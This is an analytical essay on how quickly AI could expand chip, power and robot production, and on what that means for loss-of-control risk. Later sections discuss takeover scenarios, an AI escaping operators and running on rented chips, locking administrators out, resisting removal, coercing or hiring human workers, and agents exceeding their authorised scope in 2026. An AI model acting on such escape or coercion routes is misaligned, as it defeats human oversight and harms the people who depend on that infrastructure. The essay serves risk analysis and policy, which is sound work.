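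In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss three phases of explosive industrial growth. AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines copy themselves, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. They also consider whether doubling times could fall to a week. Duckweed can double its mass in two or three days, so such speeds are physically possible. But duckweed doesn't make advanced chips, and nobody has built a general-purpose factory that works like a plant.

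Binder's yearly doubling is much better grounded, but it is weaker evidence about chips than about industry as a whole. Even 402 industries are broad categories, so an average for makers of specialised machinery can't show that one company supplies all the EUV lithography machines or that a few hundred people make their optics. The economy could double its output of motors and steel while a shortage of mirrors held back chip production.

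In reply to a similar objection, Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of labour. This argument works for tasks that many people can learn quickly, but much less well for tasks that require years of specialised experience, unless AI can supply the expertise and leave people only the manual part.

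### Time that thinking does not shorten

Construction takes time however quickly someone plans it. Concrete has to harden, ships have to cross oceans, and technicians have to test equipment after it arrives. Suppose a project takes 24 months, 6 of them for design and paperwork. If AI makes that part 100 times faster:

6 ÷ 100 + 18 ≈ 18 months

The project finishes only a quarter sooner, and even infinitely fast planning would save just two days more.

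Research has the same problem when each experiment depends on the result of the last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper that expects AI to bring a century of technological progress within a decade, tests this against its own conclusion. In its main model, ten million times the research effort by the end of a decade brings over 300 years' worth of progress. In an alternative model, researchers do the parallel work first, and extra effort then has less and less to contribute. The speed of progress depends on the logarithm of research effort, S:

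speed relative to today = ln(S) ÷ ln(S today)

If ln(S today) is 4/3, which matches the paper's assumption about present returns, multiplying effort by ten million makes progress only about 13 times as fast. This figure doesn't account for new ideas getting harder to find. The paper concedes that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear.

The paper still expects the century of progress, partly because AI could design far better experiments, reuse old data and replace some tests with simulations. AI scientists could also direct people to run more experiments until robots took over that work. It adds that rapid progress in mathematics or computing could make up for slow progress elsewhere. That may be true of technology in general, but progress in mathematics can't make up for a lack of electrical transformers.

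### Changing the method

The 24-month example assumes that builders keep following the same steps in the same order. AI might find a different way to build, such as having a factory assemble standard modules while workers prepare the site. If that halved the 18 months, the project would take nine months.

xAI's Colossus shows how much a change of method can save. Epoch AI compares its 122 days with a typical two years for a data centre of that size. Eliminating six months of planning would account for less than a third of the difference, so most of the saving had to come from the building work. xAI moved into an empty factory in Memphis and ran gas turbines on site instead of waiting for a full grid connection. People did this without advanced AI, which suggests that ordinary schedules contain a lot of avoidable delay.

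However, xAI saved time by using a building and turbines that others had already built. A company can repeat that only while empty factories and spare turbines last. An economy that tried to double every year would use them up and then have to wait for new ones.

Builders have fewer ways to speed up chip plants. The GATE paper cites a study of 635 plants built between 1990 and 2020. They took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. The slowest region could save about a quarter of the time by matching the fastest, a far smaller gain than xAI's. Epoch AI's estimate of four to five years for an American plant includes permits and other preparation. Even if AI eliminated all that preparation, construction would still take roughly two and a half years at the average American pace since 2010.

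AI could probably gain more at first by raising the output of existing plants. It might reduce the share of faulty chips, keep lithography machines running more of the time, or design chips that need fewer exposures. These improvements require experiments on real wafers but no new plants. They would raise the limit on chip production but could not remove it, because a machine that already runs 90% of the time has little idle time left.

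### What AI contributes so far

The best-known result in using AI to design chips is disputed. In a 2021 article in *Nature*, Google researchers reported that an AI system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as engineers did. Google says it has used the system for several generations of its own AI chips. In 2023, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested the method independently and found that older techniques and commercial software generally did better. Google replied that the San Diego team hadn't trained the system on earlier chips first and had given it too little computing power. Even if Google is right, the system speeds up only one stage of design and doesn't speed up manufacturing.

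Most evidence from factories comes from the companies themselves. Nvidia said in 2024 that generative AI had doubled the speed of its software for designing the masks that carry circuit patterns, and that TSMC was starting to use the software. Faster calculation helps engineers try more patterns, but it doesn't increase the number of wafers a lithography machine can expose. Advanced plants already move wafers automatically, so most of the remaining human work is construction, maintenance and solving process problems.

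Grid planning may offer quicker gains. The American grid operator MISO reported that Pearl Street's software took ten days to largely reproduce a connection study that had originally taken nearly two years. The software mostly automates conventional engineering simulations, so the result is more evidence about automation than about advanced AI. In practice, it also resembles the 24-month example, because a developer with a finished study still has to wait two to three years for transformers.

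General-purpose robots remain far from running a chip plant. Binder reports that robots in 2026 can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and that language models can direct robot arms and drones. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. Robot bodies may be affordable at these prices, but that doesn't mean the robots can do a technician's job.

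Binder argues that the main obstacle to machines doing skilled physical work has always been control. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots, so machines can do such work when a competent person guides them. He expects that AI able to do every remote job will be able to guide them too. That is plausible, but it depends on AI that doesn't exist yet. Binder himself says that current AI is not close to AGI and that he has failed to automate his own job.

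### How GATE turns output into chips

GATE simulates a loop in which investment in AI raises economic output, which then funds more investment. Each year a planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI hardware, hardware research and software research. The planner also divides the available compute between training AI and running it. Better-trained AI can do more kinds of work, and running more copies gets more work done.

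AI can do 10% of tasks at the start and all of them once effective training compute reaches about 3e36 FLOP. That figure includes gains from better algorithms and allows for AI that spends longer on hard tasks. Once automation begins to spread, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do.

The model does make rapid expansion expensive. If chip purchases over a year equal a fraction x of the existing stock, the default settings multiply their cost by:

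[(1 + 2x)⁴ − 1] ÷ 8x

In GATE, buying half the existing stock of chips in a year costs 3.75 times as much per chip as buying slowly, and buying the equivalent of the whole stock costs ten times as much. That penalty looks too high for recent years, when AI compute more than doubled annually without such a mark-up, partly because AI companies could take over capacity built for other products. It may be too low for later years, because a planner in the model can always expand faster with enough money. Epoch AI notes that GATE doesn't explicitly represent steps that have to happen one after another.

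Fast growth in GATE comes mainly from the assumption that AI workers can multiply far faster than people. Another important assumption is how easily plentiful work on some tasks makes up for scarce work on others. If AI supplied unlimited labour for a share f of tasks and people's work on the rest stayed the same, the default settings would multiply the total labour input by:

(1 − f)^(−1/0.65)

That is 1.7 times at 30% automation and about 35 times at 90%. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the world economy in its model can grow by more than 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. Growth of 30% a year requires automating roughly 50–70% of tasks.

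The planner also knows what the investment will achieve and puts 24% of world output, or $25 trillion, into AI in 2025. That is about sixty times the four largest technology companies' capital spending that year. By default, the model predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. They tried adding uncertain returns, developers who capture only part of the benefit, and workers who can't change jobs. Growth still reached 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, and passed 30% around full automation.

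This shows that ordinary economic bottlenecks don't easily prevent rapid growth once AI can do most work. It is much less informative about when AI could build its own hardware, because GATE doesn't separate manual tasks from intellectual ones, so AI that can do all tasks is assumed to be able to install lithography machines. The model also represents limits on electricity and chip plants only through the cost of expanding quickly. In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Golub asked for a clearer economic justification of some components, especially the trade-off between training AI and running it for longer.

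Other economists' forecasts are far lower. *forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists AI's effect on growth as 30% in GATE, 0.2% in an International Monetary Fund paper and 0.4–1.3% in a paper from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The estimates differ largely because the studies address different questions; in GATE, AI can go on to automate everything.

### From AI researchers to AI-built hardware

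AI researchers could expand their own hardware fastest by designing better chips for existing factories, which might take about a year, including production and testing. Adding factory capacity to make more chips would take longer. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade of an existing plant takes about two years, including a 12–18 month wait for equipment. Even if AI eliminated the preparation, building a new plant at past construction speeds would take roughly one and a half to two and a half years, depending on the location. An industry that grew without human workers would first need large numbers of capable robots, and in Binder's model, producing tens of millions of them takes several years.

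A reasonable estimate is therefore two to five years for AI to greatly increase chip production with human help, and perhaps five to ten years for it to do so largely without people. These are judgements based on current lead times, and either could be wrong by years.

Estimates differ partly because they measure from different starting points. Binder starts with AI that can do all intellectual work, including controlling robots. AI that can only do machine-learning research might arrive well before that, and counting from its arrival would give a longer interval. Forecasters also disagree about how far lead times can shrink and how much governments would allow. Binder considers a delay of a few years negligible compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, but whether physical limits would give people time to respond could depend on those years.

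AI software could also keep improving while the factories are being planned. If the loop of AI improving its own software accelerates on existing chips, the AI that eventually directs construction could be far more capable than the AI available when planning began, and schedules based on human managers would be a poor guide. If the loop fades, the AI would be little more capable than before, and the factories would still have to wait for the same lithography machines.

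## How much infrastructure would a loss of control need?

AI will probably need years to expand its own hardware. That delay protects people only from dangers that require new hardware. A takeover after an intelligence explosion might require a lot of it, but an AI system that escaped its operators' control in an existing data centre would require none. People could also lose influence gradually as companies and governments bought more AI.

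### Degrees of severity

Stix and colleagues found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works on the future of AI. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage, which the researchers used as a rough measure of both severity and persistence.

| Degree | Meaning | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that is easy to contain, costing less than about $1.4 billion | 0 |
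| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that is difficult but possible to contain | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Total and permanent harm, such as human extinction | 4 |

The $1.4 billion comes from a US government threshold for cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation.

Great harm doesn't always require much new hardware. Stix and colleagues think society will probably enter a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough ability, access and permission that misalignment (a system pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) or an ordinary malfunction could cause a loss of control. Companies create much of this vulnerability by connecting AI to important systems, which doesn't require new power stations.

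### A sudden takeover

In the most familiar scenario, a misaligned superintelligence causes human extinction or permanent decline in one abrupt event. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. The AI acquires computing resources that make it more capable, and therefore better able to acquire more. Because finance, industry and communications are closely connected, it can spread through all of them before anything limits its growth.

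This scenario first needs an intelligence explosion. If better software can drive one on existing chips, shortages of new chips, electricity or money would delay it very little. If AI research needs ever more experiments, or if returns to software research are too low, the explosion would need new hardware, so a shortage anywhere in the supply chain could delay it.

The AI would then have to turn intelligence into physical power. Ajeya Cotra describes an extreme case in which every country relies on a fully automated military, so AI systems could easily take over. Automating those militaries would require enormous numbers of robots and weapons, and shortages of factories, minerals or electricity could delay that by years.

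*AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could take over by outnumbering them. This would take many chips. If growth continues, the world will have the equivalent of about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, enough to run roughly 40 million copies of a large model, or 0.5% of the human population. Matching the population would take about six more years if compute grew 2.5-fold a year, and ten if it grew 1.7-fold. More efficient software would shorten both times. The AI systems would also need to outnumber only the people in a position to stop them.

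How much force AIs would need is disputed. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American opinion article about his team's research at the think tank RAND, Vermeer (2025) lists four things an AI would have to do to cause human extinction: adopt that aim, control the physical systems that pose the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and carry on without people afterwards.

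The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, replies in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that this sets the bar too high, because conquerors rarely kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The example shows that taking control can require few deaths, but not that it requires little force, because a German army had already invaded. An AI without an army would need another way to make its threats credible, such as holding critical infrastructure hostage.

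### Systems outside control in existing data centres

An AI system could also act outside its operators' control without an intelligence explosion. Stix and colleagues describe a Bounded scenario in which an AI locks administrators out of critical systems. Hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow. In this scenario, the AI uses only equipment that people installed for other purposes.

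The hardware for one copy is modest. A model with a trillion parameters needs at least 25 H100 chips. At $2 an hour for each chip, renting them for a year would cost:

25 × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $440,000

A shortage that tripled rents would raise the yearly bill for 25 chips to $1.3 million, which a system able to earn or steal money might still afford. Those chips could run about 25 copies at once. A million copies would need about a million chips, costing roughly $17.5 billion a year, and somebody would probably notice use on that scale. A small number of escaped copies could therefore run in existing data centres much more easily than a large number.

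The system would also need abilities, such as evading oversight, that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found lacking at the end of 2025. A lack of new chips or power stations could delay this scenario if developers needed larger training runs to produce those abilities, but it would give little protection once a capable enough model existed. Stix and colleagues instead recommend limiting where companies deploy AI, which tools it can use and what it has permission to do.

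In 2026, developers' own AI agents acted outside their authorised scope on existing hardware, so small failures don't require more infrastructure. By Stix and colleagues' standard, these incidents were probably Deviations, since the developers regained control and the known damage appears to have been far below $1.4 billion. They are weak evidence about large failures. An agent that exceeds its permissions may still be unable to pay for its own chips, keep running for months while its owners try to stop it, or hold power over people who know what it is doing. The incidents also don't show that a large failure would need much more hardware, because better abilities or wider permissions might be enough.

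### Gradual loss of influence

Kasirzadeh's alternative to the decisive hypothesis is the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover until some event causes an irreversible collapse. This doesn't require any single AI system to be superintelligent. Her example takes place in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, household devices are insecure, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven attack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust one another go to war.

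Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most economies recovered.

People could also lose influence without a collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to provide schools and listen to the public. Companies need customers, and most customers get their money from work. In the United States, wages and other labour costs make up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%.

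If AI did most of the work, these pressures would weaken even if nobody intended it. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care what citizens wanted. People could still vote, but companies that profited from AI could use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Firms that insisted on human judgement would lose business to competitors that let AI decide.

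Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people remain comfortable, perhaps through benefits or shares in AI companies, but no longer decide what the economy is for. In the absolute case, they struggle to get necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

This process requires AI that is good enough, cheap enough and widely used, but not a sudden jump in capability. A shortage of chips could limit how fast AI spreads. 40 million copies working around the clock would put in as many hours as about 170 million people working 40-hour weeks, or roughly 5% of the world's workforce. Even if the copies could do every job, replacing most workers would take many more chips or much more efficient models. A long chip shortage would therefore delay mass unemployment more reliably than it would delay an AI's escape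 from a data centre.

A shortage gives less protection against people losing influence over decisions. Far fewer people set budgets, choose investments or draft laws than drive lorries or care for patients, so AI could take over much of that decision-making with a small share of the world's chips. Higher chip prices wouldn't prevent this either. If one H100 could do the work of a person paid $25 an hour, its rent would have to rise more than twelvefold before the person became cheaper.

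Scarcity could even make absolute disempowerment worse, because people would compete with AI for a smaller supply. The memory shortage of 2026 is a mild example. AI companies outbid phone makers for memory, and the cheapest phones became harder to afford. People still ran the AI companies, so this was ordinary competition between buyers, but it shows how AI's demand can raise the price of other things people need.

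*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path, from widespread use of AI to lost jobs to people who can't afford to live. It concludes that much of the protection has to come late in that path, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. A chip shortage could help by giving people more time to do this, but they would still have to do it.

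The strength of public resistance matters at least as much. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the danger worse. He argues that people notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so they are unlikely to slide into disempowerment without major conflict. The American votes against data centres in November 2026 partly support him, but residents' complaints were mostly local. People who oppose a nearby data centre may still use AI at work and let it make more of their decisions.

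Jedlička also expects anticipation of advanced AI to cause upheaval before the technology arrives. That upheaval would require no new infrastructure. For example, governments could fight over chip plants because they believed a rival was close to superintelligence, even if shortages were holding that rival back.

### AI's dependence on people

Data centres need people to run power stations, replace broken parts and make new chips. An AI that killed everyone would therefore soon lose its electricity. Running out of working chips would be a far less urgent problem. The large cloud companies expect servers to last about six years, and if a sixth of the remaining chips failed each year, 40% would still work after five years.

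Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, accepts this argument as far as extinction is concerned. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died. It would need robots to maintain the grid, mine quartz, make wafers and build data centres, and it would have to solve unforeseen problems. Until such a population exists, AI systems that wiped out humanity would also destroy themselves.

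In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics for years, disagree about when AI could manage without humans. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

One reason for the gap is that Cotra thinks robots mainly lack good enough minds, which better AI could supply, while Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind. Human hands have a fine sense of touch, and a human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs within days. Even after someone built a robot as capable as a person, Lee expects that making a hundred million or more would take another 10 to 20 years.

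They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of technicians know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these tasks because chip production is so profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her reply is stronger for chip factories than for the thousands of less profitable industries that supply them. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile where a robot does 99% of the work but somebody still has to be there for the rest.

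An AI could keep people alive to run the infrastructure it depends on. In her essay, Cotra says that AI systems might firmly control the world while still relying on people for physical work, and that they could manipulate or coerce some of those people. The Existential Risk Observatory adds that an AI could steal money and hire people. It would not have to deceive each worker separately, because power station staff and chip makers already keep AI running for wages, and most would have no reason to stop if they didn't know who was ultimately giving the orders.

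If this reply is right, extinction would have to wait until AI could do without people, but AI could take control before then. It would be vulnerable in the meantime. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. If even a small fraction of them found out what was happening and refused to work, they could do great damage. Once AI needed only thousands or hundreds of people, it could much more easily coerce them or find willing helpers. Cotra wants researchers to estimate how many people AI needs and track the number over time, since nobody has yet mapped which workers it depends on.

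An AI might instead rely on people at first and replace them with robots later. Building the robots and factories could take five to ten years, even with advanced AI directing the work. Lee thinks AI could run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them all, although he doubts that people would accept it. Cotra also considers it possible that a superintelligence could design microscopic machines that copy themselves, and so do without most of today's industry. Lee thinks such machines might take decades to develop.

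The dependence argument also assumes that the AI wants to survive and understands what it needs. A system that misjudged how long the grid would run without people, or that didn't care about its own future, could cause a catastrophe that destroyed it as well.

### Infrastructure as a means of oversight

Some people see the same dependence as an opportunity for governments. Few companies make advanced chips, so officials could track where most of the chips go by monitoring those companies. The largest data centres are visible from space, and most need permission to connect to the grid. A government could require their owners to report who uses the chips and for what, have inspectors check the reports, and refuse more power to owners who didn't comply. In an emergency, it could order the grid operator to disconnect a site.

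The Texas audit of 2026 shows that this kind of leverage works for simpler questions, since nearly all the data centre projects answered a grid operator that could delay their connection. But the state was checking electricity demand, and neither a meter nor a satellite can show what a model is learning. Sites with their own gas turbines would also be harder to switch off, although most would still depend on a pipeline.

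To guard against a sudden takeover, Kasirzadeh proposes central control of advanced AI development, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulating harm, she proposes many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. Monitoring chips and power connections suits central control much better, because it can locate a huge training run but can't detect voters' loss of trust in the news.

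Slower hardware growth would also give people more time to prepare, though less than one might expect. If installed compute grew 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, their combined effect would rise a thousandfold in 3.4 years. If compute grew only 1.7-fold a year, the same rise would take 4.2 years, about ten months longer. The delay would be greater if scarce compute also slowed the search for better algorithms.

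Efficiency gains also make a given capability harder to monitor. Suppose training a certain model in 2026 takes a 1,000-megawatt site, and chips do 35% more computing per watt each year. The table shows the power needed to train an equally capable model in the same time, using the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s range for algorithmic efficiency.

| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
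|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 370 MW | 137 MW | 51 MW |
| Threefold | 247 MW | 61 MW | 15 MW |
| Sixfold | 123 MW | 15 MW | 2 MW |

In the middle row, the training fits on a 25-megawatt site in less than three years. Sites of that size are much more common than gigawatt campuses and much easier to hide. A government can therefore learn about new capabilities early by watching the largest sites, but this can't keep those capabilities confined to a few places for long.

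Relying on a few companies also creates risks. A government that controls the chip supply can use it to stop a reckless developer, but also to build its own power or weaken its opponents. If regulators license only a few developers, those developers could end up with most of the world's AI and much of the influence that comes with it. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of feedback between wealth and policy. A misaligned AI might also take over more easily if a few companies' systems ran most of the economy, because it would have fewer separate organisations to overcome.

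A government could use its control over large sites to order a pause in training. If factories kept making chips during the pause, developers would accumulate a hardware overhang. If the pause lasted from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028, the world's AI compute would grow about 6.5-fold on the recent trend. A developer that kept its share could then start a training run 6.5 times as large as before, without first testing the sizes in between. If researchers had also made algorithms three times as efficient each year, effective compute would jump nearly sixtyfold. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 was far too short to create a large overhang, since compute grows by only about 4% in two weeks.

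The overhang would probably be smaller in practice. Developers would use many of the new chips to serve customers, and investors would pay for fewer chips if nobody could train larger models. A government could also limit chip purchases during the pause, or allow training to resume only in small steps. Limiting purchases would prevent most of the build-up, but only if the other countries that buy advanced chips did the same. It would also hurt chip makers and cloud companies as well as AI laboratories.
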